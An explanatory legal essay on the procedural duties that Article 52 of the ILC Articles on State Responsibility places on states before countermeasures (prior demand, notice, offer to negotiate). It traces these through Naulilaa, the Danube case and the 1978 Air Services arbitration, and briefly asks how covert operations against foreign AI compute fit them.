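# Prior demand, notice and offer to negotiate before countermeasures, and whether covert strikes on foreign AI compute can meet them

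## Countermeasures and the procedure that must come before them

In international law, a countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take against another state that has wronged it, to make that state stop the wrong or repair the harm. It does not involve armed force. The usual reason for allowing countermeasures is that international law has no police, and few courts that can hear a case unless both sides agree. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a research paper for the London institute Chatham House, explains that outside the UN Security Council, which deals with peace and security, each state has to enforce its own rights.

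An internationally wrongful act, or breach, is conduct, including a failure to act, that international law attributes to a state and that violates an obligation of that state. The International Law Commission (2007), in the record of its 2001 session, gives the example of the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. The state whose rights the breach violates is the injured state. The state that committed the breach is the responsible state, which must then cease the conduct, if it is continuing, and make reparation for the injury. A countermeasure is a means of getting the responsible state to do both.

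Suppose two states have a treaty that lets each side's airlines land at the other's airports, and one of them shuts the other's airlines out. The injured state may then close its own airports to the wrongdoer's airlines, although the treaty still binds it and the closure would otherwise be a breach. Once the wrongdoer reopens its airports and makes good the losses, the injured state must reopen its own. The injured state could instead suspend payments it owes the wrongdoer, since the response need not mirror the breach. But a response under the same or a closely related obligation is more likely to be proportionate.

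The treaty stays in force throughout, but the countermeasure temporarily removes the wrongfulness of not performing it. Lawyers call this a "circumstance precluding wrongfulness". It works much like a defence in a domestic court, and the state relying on it must prove the facts that support it.

Older writers called such acts reprisals, a word that also covered armed retaliation. After the UN Charter of 1945 took away the right to go to war unilaterally, "reprisals" gradually came to mean only certain wartime acts, and "countermeasures" replaced it for peaceful ones. GCSP (2024), from a Geneva security policy centre, traces the change to a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over air services and the International Court's 1980 judgment in the Tehran hostages case.

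### Other responses, and whether they require a warning

A wronged state has other options, and most of them carry no duty to tell the other side beforehand.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation. A state needs no justification to limit diplomatic contacts, withdraw voluntary aid or impose an embargo that no treaty forbids. Miron (2022) points out in *Countermeasures and Sanctions* that international law does not regulate retorsion, so other states can hardly challenge its motive or intensity unless the measures amount to unlawful intervention in the target's internal affairs.

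Self-defence, the right to respond to an armed attack, can justify force. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state to report its actions to the Security Council afterwards, but the state does not have to warn the attacker beforehand.

Unlike self-defence and countermeasures, the plea of necessity does not depend on anything the other state did. A state pleads that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state, or if the pleading state contributed to the situation. The International Law Commission counts the *Caroline* incident of 1837 as an early instance of necessity, although lawyers usually cite it as self-defence. British forces entered United States territory and destroyed an American-owned vessel that was carrying recruits and supplies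 to insurgents in Canada. The law on the use of force had a quite different basis at the time. The conditions for the plea, in Article 25 of the Commission's articles, include no duty to warn.

Of these four, only countermeasures oblige a state to address its target before it acts. (A state may also suspend a whole treaty after the other side's material breach, but that remedy falls under the law of treaties, which has its own notice rules.) A government that would rather not give warning therefore has a reason to present its act as something other than a countermeasure. But retorsion cannot excuse the breach of any obligation, self-defence requires an armed attack, and necessity is rarely available. Governments often avoid choosing a category. Dias notes that they seldom label their countermeasures as such, which makes it hard to tell the forms of self-help apart.

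### The ILC Articles and their legal weight

Most of the detailed rules on countermeasures come from the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, or ILC Articles. The International Law Commission (ILC), an expert body that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law, chose the topic in 1949 and finished the articles and a long commentary in 2001.

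The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly addressed them in a resolution, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001), which it passed without a vote. In the operative wording that appears with the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the Assembly "takes note" of the Articles and commends them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption". The Commission described the text as a mixture of codification (writing down existing law) and progressive development (proposing improvements). An article therefore binds states generally only so far as it matches customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a general practice and accept it as legally required.

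Some articles plainly pass that test. In 2002 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the Articles are not a binding legal instrument, but in the same passage it treated the proportionality rule in Article 51 as a recognised principle of customary law.

According to the International Law Commission, some of its members wanted to delete the whole chapter on countermeasures in 2001, partly because they found its procedural conditions too strict and out of line with the decisions of courts and arbitrators. Others wanted to keep it because it set clearer limits than the vague customary rules. The Commission kept the chapter but agreed to simplify the procedural article and bring it substantially into line with two decisions, the 1978 Air Services award and the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams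 on the Danube.

States have not settled the matter since. When the Assembly's legal committee took up the Articles again in October 2025, Thornton (2025), in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, said for the United States that certain articles go beyond existing customary law, but did not name them. The United Kingdom's statement to the same meeting, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), was more supportive, describing the Articles as increasingly embedded in state practice while acknowledging that governments still disagree about how much of the text reflects custom. The United Nations' official summary of the session, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, records a split between states that want to negotiate a convention and states that fear reopening the text. The committee will return to the question in 2028.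 For now, citing "the ILC Articles" does not by itself show that a given duty is law, and each article has to be assessed separately.

### What a countermeasure may aim at and how far it may go

Articles 49 to 51 limit what a countermeasure may do. It may aim only to induce the responsible state to cease the breach and make reparation, so punishment does not qualify. It must target the responsible state. Other states and private companies may suffer side effects, such as lost trade, but the countermeasure does not excuse violating a third state's rights. It must be temporary and, as far as possible, let the injured state later resume performing the obligations it suspended. It may not involve the threat or use of force, and it may not affect fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules against reprisals or other peremptory norms (rules from which no state may depart, even by agreement).

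Two more exclusions in Article 50 protect the channels the two states could use to resolve their dispute. The injured state must still respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives, and it must follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between the two states.

Article 51 adds that the measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. A measure can meet this test even if it causes greater losses than the breach did. In the Air Services case, the tribunal accepted American measures that hit the French carriers rather harder than the French action had hit the American side, because a question of principle was also involved. In the Danube case, the International Court agreed that Hungary had broken its treaty, but held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted the river and deprived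 Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

Countermeasures require an actual breach, but at the outset only the injured state has decided that there was one. According to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* chapter, a state that acts on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". The standard is objective, so if the other state committed no breach, the supposed countermeasure loses its justification, and the state that took it may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. The Commission rejects the idea that a sincere belief is enough, which might be drawn from the Air Services tribunal's remark that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". It points out that the tribunal went on to find an actual breach by France.

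Mexico's defence failed under this rule in 2008. A company, Corn Products International, had challenged a Mexican tax, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure against alleged American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement. The tribunal called a prior breach an absolute precondition for countermeasures. It had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States, which was not a party to the case, had committed one, so it could not uphold the defence. It also rejected the defence on a separate ground, finding that the company had rights of its own that a measure against the United States could not take away.

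### Article 52, paragraph by paragraph

Article 52(1) sets out what an injured state must do before taking countermeasures. Under subparagraph (a), it must call on the responsible state to stop the breach and make reparation. Lawyers often call this prior demand by its French name, *sommation*. Under subparagraph (b), it must notify the responsible state of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The order is not strict, and the injured state may send the demand and the notice close together or even at the same time. In most disputes, the two governments have been arguing for months before anyone considers countermeasures, so the injured state has already made its demand and need not repeat it.

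The second paragraph makes an exception for urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. The International Law Commission was concerned that a responsible state, warned of an asset freeze, could empty its bank accounts in the injured state before the freeze began. The Commission gives temporary freezes and stay orders as examples of what the exception could cover. By its wording, the exception lifts only the duties in subparagraph (b) to give notice and offer to negotiate, and does not mention the demand in subparagraph (a).

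Paragraph 3 bars the injured state from starting countermeasures, and requires it to suspend any already under way "without undue delay", if the breach has ceased and the dispute is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both parties. A tribunal that has not actually been set up does not count, and neither does the Security Council, because it is a political organ. The rule exists because such a court can normally order provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect each side's rights until judgment and serve the same purpose as the countermeasure. Suspension lasts while the court has the case. Article 53 separately governs the final end of a countermeasure, once the responsible state has complied with its obligations.

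Under the fourth paragraph, a responsible state loses the protection of the third if it does not take part in the proceedings in good faith, for example by refusing to appear or by ignoring an interim order or the final judgment. The injured state may then resume its countermeasures.

The Commission imposed a procedure because self-help is "liable to abuse", especially since states are so unequal in power. A strong state can invent a grievance, or honestly misjudge one, and badly hurt a weaker state before any court considers the matter, if one ever does. The steps in paragraph 1 provide a little of what a judge otherwise would. The accused state learns the claim against it and has some opportunity to answer. It also learns what is coming and can reconsider while it would still lose little by giving way. Miron describes the Articles as a tool for taming private justice and sees a further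 benefit in that third parties can judge a state's conduct against the Articles' conditions.

These benefits depend on the responsible state being told, but a covert operation hides its author from the target, and sometimes hides that anything happened at all. Cyber operations already raise this difficulty. As Dias observes, governments want to preserve both their capabilities and the advantage of surprise. She considers the existing rules flexible enough to allow covert responses, though she reports that some lawyers question whether a demand has to come first when a cyber operation calls for an urgent response.

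The same difficulty arises with AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and supporting systems used to train and run AI models. If a government gives notice before it secretly disables a foreign data centre, the target has time to disconnect the machines and will have a good idea who did it. If the government gives no notice, it preserves surprise but omits a step that Article 52 requires.

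## The demand that the other state stop its breach

Article 52(1)(a) requires the injured state to make its prior demand "in accordance with article 43". Article 43 requires only that a state give notice of its claim when it "invokes the responsibility" of another state, which means taking a fairly formal step such as presenting a claim or starting a case. The state may also specify what the other state should do to stop its breach and what form reparation should take, but it does not have to.

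### Who must speak, and what the message must contain

The demand must come from the injured state. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the other state owed the obligation to it individually, as under a two-party treaty. If the obligation was owed to a group of states, a breach injures a particular member if it affects that member especially badly, as when pollution of the high seas reaches its beaches. A breach injures every member if it undermines the bargain for all of them, as in a disarmament treaty. Article 46 lets each of several injured states bring its own claim, but the Articles have no rule letting one rely on another's demand.

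The message must go to the responsible state, which in practice means its government. The Commission did not specify the level, because governments raise claims at different levels depending on the seriousness of the matter and relations between the two states. The notice does not have to be in writing, although James Crawford, the last special rapporteur on state responsibility (the Commission member who did the drafting), suggested in 2000 that it should be, since that is how states normally communicate. An earlier rapporteur, Arangio-Ruiz, had also thought that legal certainty might call for writing, but his fourth report, *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États* (1992), advised leaving the point out of the Articles.

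The Commission supports its relaxed view of form with a 1992 judgment, *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru*. Nauru, independent since 1968, had sued Australia over the restoration of land mined for phosphate before independence, and Australia objected that the claim came too late. The press had reported that Nauru's new president mentioned the claim in his independence day speech, and he had twice raised the question with Australian authorities, but he put it in writing only in October 1983. The International Court let the case go ahead. The Commission concludes that it was enough for Australia to know of the claim through communications from Nauru. However, the Court was deciding whether delay had barred a lawsuit, and a state that relies on an equally thin record to justify breaking its own obligations is asking for much more.

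According to the Commission, a state must make a specific claim to invoke another's responsibility. Criticising the other state for a breach, calling on it to observe the obligation, or even protesting and reserving its rights is not enough. Crawford required notice so that the accused state would know the allegation and could respond by stopping the conduct or offering some reparation. Together, these points mean that the demand must at least identify the conduct, assert that it violates an obligation owed to the sender, and ask the recipient to put it right. The sender need not name a precise remedy, but doing so helps because the recipient then knows what would end the matter.

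An injured state can also ask for too much or too little. The Commission notes that the injured state's list of remedies does not bind the other state, which owes only what the law requires. A government that refuses an inflated demand has therefore not necessarily refused to comply with its obligations. In an old arbitration, the *Russian Indemnity* case, Russia asked for too little. Its embassy had repeatedly asked Turkey for the principal of a debt without mentioning interest or damages for delay. Turkey paid that amount, and the tribunal held that Russia had given up the rest. An injured state that asks only for the breach to stop, and gets that, may likewise find it hard to justify countermeasures over compensation it never mentioned.

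The drafts differed on whether the demand should also include a threat of countermeasures. Willem Riphagen, rapporteur before Arangio-Ruiz, proposed two letters. The first would set out what the injured state required and why. The second would announce which obligations it meant to suspend, and could be sent only after at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. Some members of the Commission found this too cumbersome. Arangio-Ruiz instead proposed a single message containing the demand, the essential facts and a mention of possible countermeasures, which the injured state could choose whether to specify. The final text moved the warning into subparagraph (b), so a demand under (a) is valid without a threat of countermeasures.

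### The Naulilaa arbitration

The classic authority for the duty is the Naulilaa dispute between Portugal and Germany. In October 1914, when Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, Portuguese troops killed three members of a German party at Naulilaa, a frontier post in southern Angola. German forces from neighbouring South West Africa then destroyed several Portuguese posts. Portugal claimed damages, and Germany defended the attacks as reprisals.

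The arbitrators rejected that defence in 1928 for three reasons: the deaths had resulted from a misunderstanding, so Portugal had committed no breach; Germany had not first made a demand; and the response was out of all proportion to the incident. Under the award, a reprisal is lawful only after a *sommation* (a formal demand) has gone unanswered or failed, and the injured state must address its complaint to the government it means to act against. As Arangio-Ruiz points out, Germany denied having violated this rule but did not dispute that it existed. Germany's position is stronger evidence of a customary rule than the arbitrators' statement, because customary law depends on what states accept.

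Even so, *Naulilaa* has weaknesses as a precedent for modern countermeasures. Germany's case would have failed anyway because Portugal had committed no breach, so the award did not depend on the missing demand. The reprisals were also armed attacks, which a state can no longer justify as a response to an ordinary breach. In the Air Services arbitration, the United States argued that the demand rule covered only armed reprisals, and added that it had made its demands anyway.

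In Arangio-Ruiz's view, the duty to settle disputes peacefully, which the UN Charter has since imposed on all its members, can only have strengthened the older duty to make a demand first. One could instead infer that a milder measure needs less formality, but his view seems better, because a state makes a demand to find out whether pressure is needed at all, and it needs to know that whatever kind of pressure it has in mind.

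### The diversion of the Danube

The leading modern decision is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project threatened the environment. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began work on Variant C, a substitute it could run alone. Hungary declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory and diverted most of the water away from the shared stretch. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up, and Hungary and Slovakia agreed to submit it to the Court.

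The Court held that Hungary had had no right to stop work. It then considered whether the diversion was a lawful countermeasure, although Slovakia's main argument was that Variant C had not been unlawful in the first place. In paragraphs 83 to 87 of the judgment, it set out the conditions:

- The measure must respond to a previous wrongful act of another state and be directed against that state. The diversion met this condition.
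- The injured state must have called on the wrongdoer to stop its conduct or make reparation. The Court found that Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary many times to resume its treaty obligations, and it treated those requests as sufficient.
- The effects of the measure must be commensurate with the injury. Here the diversion failed.
- The purpose must be to induce the wrongdoer to comply, so the measure must be reversible. The Court did not need to decide whether this one was.

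The Court held that ordinary diplomatic requests to get on with the works met the second condition. It did not look for a document headed "demand" or a warning that Czechoslovakia would take countermeasures. The Court's wording is also slightly looser than Article 52, since it refers to stopping the conduct *or* making reparation. A state that had asked only for the breach to stop would satisfy it.

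Czechoslovakia's repeated demands did not entitle it to take over a shared river, because a countermeasure must meet every condition, including proportionality. On proportionality, the Court relied on its predecessor's 1929 ruling in a case about the River Oder that all states along a navigable river have equal rights in it. The Court extended that principle to other uses of rivers. The International Law Commission observes that, under this approach, proportionality depends on the nature of the rights at stake as well as the size of the loss.

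The Court's list includes a demand but omits two other steps that now appear in Article 52, notice of the decision and an offer to negotiate. The omission may mean little. Crawford, who had appeared for Hungary in the case, wrote three years later that the two governments had negotiated exhaustively, so the point did not arise. Two details make that explanation less than certain. First, the Court mentioned the purpose of the measure although it did not have to rule on it, so it was not confining itself to what it needed to decide. Second, it cited the Commission's 1996 draft, which contained a duty to negotiate and had no separate clause on a demand, yet it left out the duty and stated the demand more firmly than the draft did. Crawford then wrote an express demand into his own proposals, citing the judgment as proof that general international law already required one.

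### What states have done in practice

Two cases would be a narrow basis for a rule of customary law. Arangio-Ruiz looked for wider support in about 150 years of disputes.

Most of Arangio-Ruiz's early examples involve warships. In 1901, for instance, France seized the Ottoman customs house at Mytilene over wrongs to French citizens and companies, but only after long and repeated demands and a specific warning. It held the customs house until the Ottoman government gave way. Arangio-Ruiz cites such cases, without defending gunboat diplomacy, because even governments that were ready to use force thought they could not skip the demand. An example from 1855 looks much more like a modern countermeasure. The United States protested to China over the ill-treatment of an American. The Secretary of State authorised his envoy to withhold money owed to China, up to the amount of the claim, only after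 the Chinese authorities had admitted the violation but refused to pay.

Arangio-Ruiz concedes that it is unclear whether nineteenth-century states felt legally bound to make a demand, and says only that a customary rule, if it did not yet exist, was close to forming. He considers the rule to have been established by the interwar period, when the *Naulilaa* tribunal stated it and the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, included it in a 1934 resolution on reprisals.

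Later practice is mostly consistent with this. After the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the American chargé d'affaires immediately protested to the Iranian government and insisted that it protect the embassy and its staff. Iran's head of state forbade contact with a special envoy from Washington, but the envoy protested to senior officials by telephone. The United States took care to tell the International Court of Justice about these steps, and said they came several days before its economic and political measures against Iran.

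States have not always made a demand first. They sometimes sent troops to rescue their nationals from immediate danger without contacting the local government, which Arangio-Ruiz attributes to urgency. Asset freezes are more awkward exceptions for a rule about peaceful measures. The United States froze Bulgarian, Hungarian, Polish and Romanian assets soon after the Second World War, and Iranian assets after the embassy seizure. Britain seized Albanian gold. The record does not always show a prior demand in these cases. Ghana, by contrast, froze French assets in 1960 only after repeated protests against nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara.

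Arangio-Ruiz gives two explanations: freezes are usually temporary and purely economic (although some lasted for decades), and a number of writers class them as protective measures that need no demand. He also discusses Cuba's measures against American property after the United States cut imports of Cuban sugar, and Libya's measures against British assets in a dispute over islands in the Persian Gulf. He suggests that a formal demand would have been superfluous in these cases because the states were already in an open dispute and had exchanged accusations and arguments.

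The second explanation is more convincing, and it also fits the Iranian freeze because, by his own account, the United States had protested days earlier. It does not fit the freeze of Iraqi assets in August 1990, which the United States, Britain and France ordered as soon as they heard of the invasion of Kuwait. But those three states had not been invaded themselves, they acted with Kuwait's consent, and the Security Council condemned the invasion the same day. The practice mainly supports acting without a *fresh* demand, which the Commission's commentary allows, and offers much less support for acting when the injured state has made no claim at all.

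For the survey, Arangio-Ruiz worked largely from published digests, court records and press archives. A demand that one government passed privately to another might not appear in these sources, so some of the apparent exceptions may have involved a prior demand.

He thought that even protective measures should always meet the requirement. He argued that a state that has committed a breach should have the chance to comply of its own accord before countermeasures begin. The final Articles are consistent with this, since their exception for urgent measures does not waive the demand.

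### Whether a deliberate wrongdoer needs to be asked

Crawford based the demand requirement on the purpose of countermeasures, which is to obtain compliance. If the responsible state would have complied on request, pressure was unnecessary and begins to look like punishment. The 1996 draft had implied that a demand must come first, since it allowed countermeasures only as necessary in the light of the wrongdoer's response to the injured state's demands. Crawford wanted to make this explicit, so his proposal required that the injured state had called for compliance and that the responsible state had "failed or refused" to comply.

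The 2001 text keeps the demand but omits the condition that the other state has failed or refused to comply. That condition survives in the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 49, which describes the proper target of countermeasures as a state that has committed a breach and has not complied with its duties to stop the breach and make reparation.

One can object that this argument holds only if the wrongdoing state is open to persuasion. A government that ordered an operation, knew it was illegal and hid it will learn nothing from a demand. The demand also adds nothing to its obligations, because the breach creates the duty to make reparation, with or without notice. On this view, the requirement is a formality that delays the response and alerts the other state. Some governments would drop it where the breach is a cyber operation.

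The objection assumes that the breach was deliberate, but so far only the injured state has judged that. In *Naulilaa*, the German forces acted as if Portugal had wronged Germany, and the arbitrators later attributed the deaths to a misunderstanding. A demand would have given Portugal a chance to explain that before its posts were attacked. If accusing states could skip the demand whenever they believed the breach was intentional, they would skip it in the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

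A state that committed a breach deliberately may also change its mind. It may have expected the injured state not to notice or not to object, and it learns from the demand that the injured state has done both. Arangio-Ruiz allowed that the accused state might admit the act and grant some or all of what the injured state wants, which would leave no dispute to settle. He also thought that an early direct exchange could keep a quarrel from escalating.

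Under the text of the Articles, too, a state that expects a refusal still has to make the demand. Article 44, which requires private claimants in some cases to try the local courts before their government takes up the claim, covers only remedies that are "available and effective", so nobody has to bring a hopeless case. Article 52(1)(a) has no similar exception for hopeless demands. The objection does establish that some demands will be useless, and it is strongest where the demand would itself reveal something, such as how the injured state learned of the breach.

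### Four doubtful cases

A foreign minister who tells reporters that a neighbour's conduct is unlawful and has to end is, by the Commission's standard, criticising the neighbour and calling on it to observe the law, which falls short of a claim. Speaking to reporters does not in itself disqualify the statement, since the *Nauru* case suggests that even a speech reported in the press can help to prove a claim. If the minister named the act and the state behind it, and called on that state to stop and pay for the harm, there would be a fair argument that the demand was both public and valid. A statement that "those responsible" must stop is much weaker, because it gives no particular government reason to think that it is the one accused, or to answer.

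An injured state with a UN General Assembly resolution in its favour would be wise to send its own demand as well. A resolution can be clearer than many diplomatic notes, and the state it concerns will certainly hear of it. But the Assembly is not the injured state, and voting for a resolution alongside a hundred other states does not amount to claiming that one's own rights have been violated. The injured state's statements in the debate are more useful. In *Nauru* the Court gave weight to positions that Nauruan representatives had taken repeatedly before UN bodies, though only to show that Nauru had not waived its claim. State practice is of little help. When Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, the Security Council, not the Assembly, called for an immediate withdrawal. European and Commonwealth states then adopted trade sanctions at Britain's request, but they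 were not the injured state.

A state might make its demand only minutes before the measure. The Articles set no waiting period between the two. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that a state may send the demand and the notice together, but it does not say that the measure may follow at once. It explains the demand requirement by the other state's need for "some opportunity to present a response". Among the rapporteurs, Riphagen suggested allowing three months for a response, Arangio-Ruiz suggested a "reasonable" period, and Crawford had a relatively short one in mind.

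India and Pakistan argued over this point in a case that the International Court decided in 1972. After hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore and destroyed it, India closed its airspace to Pakistani civil aircraft. Pakistan complained that the ban took effect at the same moment as India's demand for compensation, and India replied that it had received no satisfactory answer. The Court did not rule on this question because it had to decide only whether the council of the UN's civil aviation agency could hear the dispute. On the Commission's reasoning, a first demand that leaves no time for a reply should fail. If the two governments have been arguing about the breach for months, a last-minute demand repeats an earlier one, so its timing does not matter.

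A conditional threat made before any breach is not a demand under Article 52, although it serves part of a demand's purpose by telling the target state the rule and the consequence of breaking it. Until a breach occurs, there is no responsible state and nothing to cease or repair, so the threatening government has no claim to give notice of.

The Danube case shows how late a breach can begin. The Court distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing one. It held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to begin work on Variant C in November 1991, and breached its obligations only when it put the scheme into operation and diverted the river in October 1992. A Hungarian ultimatum during those eleven months would have been a warning about a future wrong, so Hungary would have had to make another demand after the diversion before taking countermeasures.

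## The offer to negotiate and the 1978 Air Services arbitration

Article 52(1)(b) also requires an injured state to offer to negotiate when it gives notice of countermeasures. In its commentary, the International Law Commission does not explain what the offer must contain or how long the injured state must wait for a reply. The best guide is still the award in the 1978 Air Services arbitration between the United States and France, on which the Commission based Article 52.

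### A change of aircraft in London

A 1946 agreement between France and the United States, with a later exchange of notes, let American airlines fly from the West Coast to Paris by way of London. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) used the route on and off until 1975. In February 1978 it told the French aviation authority that it would resume service on 1 May with six flights a week, and that its Paris passengers would move from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727 in London, a switch known as a change of gauge. The agreement regulated changes of gauge in either country but did not mention changes in third countries.

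The official text of the award, the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), records what followed almost day by day. On 14 March France refused to approve the plan, reading the agreement's silence as a prohibition. On 22 March the American embassy asked the French foreign ministry to reconsider, and the two governments argued the point through diplomatic channels. Pan Am flew anyway, and French police only wrote reports on the flights of 1 and 2 May. On 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly airport, and the captain had to return to London without unloading his passengers or freight. Pan Am then suspended the service.

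The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could keep flying until the award. On 9 May, before France had answered, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, ordered Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file their schedules for flights to and from the United States. This was the first step in a procedure that allowed the Board to restrict foreign airlines whose governments had denied American carriers their rights. On 13 May France accepted arbitration in principle and proposed talks, but objected that the United States had acted before exhausting direct negotiations. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, which would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France barred Pan Am's service.

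Legal experts from the two governments met three times in June and July and signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, the day before the ban would have begun. Under the agreement, the Board had to cancel its orders at once, and Pan Am could operate 95 flights in each direction before 10 December, the deadline for the tribunal's decision. Damrosch (1980), in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?*, explains that this allowed the disputed service on exactly half the days between the start of the dispute and the deadline, although Pan Am got no benefit in practice. She was one of the American deputy agents in the case, so she knew the negotiations well but was not a neutral observer.

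In its award of 9 December, the tribunal held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London so long as the service was continuous. It held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did against the French airlines.

The parties had agreed in advance that the ruling on Pan Am's rights would be binding and the answer on countermeasures only advisory. The ban on the Los Angeles flights never took effect. The only measure that reached the French airlines was the duty to file schedules, and the United States argued that French authorities routinely required the same of American carriers. If the filing order broke no obligation, it was retorsion, not a countermeasure. The tribunal's opinion therefore mainly concerned a countermeasure that the United States had announced and then withdrawn.

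### Countermeasures while the parties are talking

France had argued that a state may resort to reprisals only when it has no other legal channel, and that Article X of the 1946 agreement provided one by sending unresolved disputes to arbitrators. According to the tribunal's summary in *Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946 case (United States/France)* (1978), the United States replied that any such rule covered only armed reprisals. It argued that the rule could not extend to peaceful measures until international tribunals were in place that could order interim protection immediately, because otherwise an accused state would have no incentive to help conclude an arbitration quickly.

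In paragraph 84 of the award, the tribunal asked whether accepting a duty to negotiate or arbitrate limits a state's freedom to take countermeasures. It considered negotiation first, and was tempted to say that good faith gives states in talks a general duty not to aggravate their dispute. Courts had already imposed such a duty on states in litigation. In 1939, for instance, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice told Bulgaria not to aggravate its dispute with Belgium over an electricity company while the case was pending.

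The tribunal was "far from rejecting" the idea, but it wanted to know how much such a duty would forbid, which depended on what the parties had undertaken. UN members have a very general obligation under Article 33 of the Charter to seek a peaceful settlement through negotiation or other means. The 1946 agreement was more specific. Its Article VIII required the two aviation authorities to consult regularly, which the tribunal read as a mandate to make good-faith efforts to negotiate on potential controversies. Article X required further consultation once a dispute had arisen.

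The tribunal found in paragraph 89 that neither general international law nor the agreement prohibited countermeasures during talks. It reasoned in paragraph 90 that countermeasures can help negotiations by restoring equality between the parties. France had stopped Pan Am's flights and so had what it wanted before the talks began. With a French service also at risk, both governments had something to lose from delay.

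The tribunal also warned that countermeasures can provoke further reactions and make the conflict worse. It said a state should therefore use them with great moderation while making a genuine effort to resolve the dispute, and that they should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness" of the opposing state. But the tribunal did not think it possible, in the existing state of international relations, to prohibit countermeasures during negotiations, especially where the state taking them also offers a procedure that could speed up a solution. It thought speed particularly important in aviation, because a disturbance in one part of the network can have wide and unforeseeable effects.

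On this reasoning, the duty not to aggravate a dispute limits which countermeasures a state may choose and how it may use them, but does not rule them out. A ban on three weekly flights that ends when the other side lifts its own ban is easy to reconcile with that duty. A measure that does lasting damage or extends the dispute to an unrelated field is much harder to reconcile with it. Crawford later made a similar point, that retaliation outside the immediate subject of a dispute may well exacerbate it.

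### When arbitration is available or under way

The tribunal next considered disputes that a court or arbitrators could settle. Many jurists thought countermeasures were unlawful while judicial or arbitral proceedings were in progress. The Institut de Droit International had gone further in its 1934 resolution on reprisals, which Damrosch quotes. The resolution prohibited even unarmed reprisals where the states were already bound to go before judges or arbitrators who could promptly order interim measures, unless the accused state was trying to evade or delay the proceedings.

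The tribunal expressed sympathy for a prohibition during proceedings but did not adopt it in full. It accepted that countermeasures lose their justification where proceedings belong to an institutional system that gives some assurance of enforcement. Outside such a system, the position depends on how far the case has advanced:

- **Before any tribunal has the case.** If the parties still need to reach an agreement to start the proceedings, the period of negotiation is not over and either may take countermeasures. This applies even if they have already agreed in principle to arbitrate.
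- **While the parties are setting up a tribunal.** One side may have a right to start the arbitration alone, as under Article X, but appointing arbitrators takes time. Countermeasures remain available during that time, on condition that the state using them does everything in its power to expedite the arbitration.
- **Once the tribunal can act.** If it can order interim measures that would achieve what the countermeasures were for, the parties lose the right to start new ones. Existing countermeasures end to the extent that the tribunal so orders. If its interim powers are narrow, the parties may keep some freedom to begin or maintain countermeasures.

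The tribunal admitted that allowing countermeasures before proceedings began might be regrettable, since the parties had promised to use arbitration. But it thought that states had not given up the right to take countermeasures in that period, and that they might accept arbitration clauses more readily if they could keep that right.

The United States passed this test easily. It had proposed arbitration the day after the incident at Orly, and the tribunal found that it had done everything it could to speed the process up. The tribunal never applied its rules for cases where a tribunal can already act. The arbitration agreement gave it power to order interim measures, but the agreement required the United States to cancel its orders on signature, four months before the inaugural hearing. It also set how often Pan Am could fly in the meantime.

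Not everyone at the time accepted that a state could take countermeasures after agreeing to arbitrate. Damrosch notes that the International Law Commission's report for 1979 still listed as a condition of reprisals that the parties had not already agreed on a procedure for peaceful settlement. The 2001 Articles contain no such condition. They require the injured state to keep following any applicable procedure, which is compatible with taking countermeasures until a tribunal is ready.

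### How much of Article 52 the award supports

In its commentary, the Commission states that the Air Services tribunal stressed the need for a prior demand, and cites paragraphs 85 to 87 of the award. Those paragraphs cover the duty not to aggravate a dispute and the different forms of the duty to negotiate, but do not mention a demand.

One can defend the citation by inference. A state cannot negotiate about a grievance that it has never raised, so a duty to negotiate in good faith presupposes that the other side knows of the claim. The facts also fit, since the American embassy had asked France to reconsider seven weeks before the Board's first order. But France had argued that an unsuccessful formal request had to precede any retaliation. The tribunal ruled for the United States without explaining whether the embassy's request was enough or whether no request was necessary. According to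 the notes in a casebook extract of the award, *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), neither state practice nor legal writers uniformly support the requirement, which is a more cautious view than the Commission's. The Danube judgment is much better authority, because in it the International Court stated the requirement explicitly.

The tribunal did not treat notice of the decision as a separate condition either, although the United States announced the flight ban six weeks ahead.

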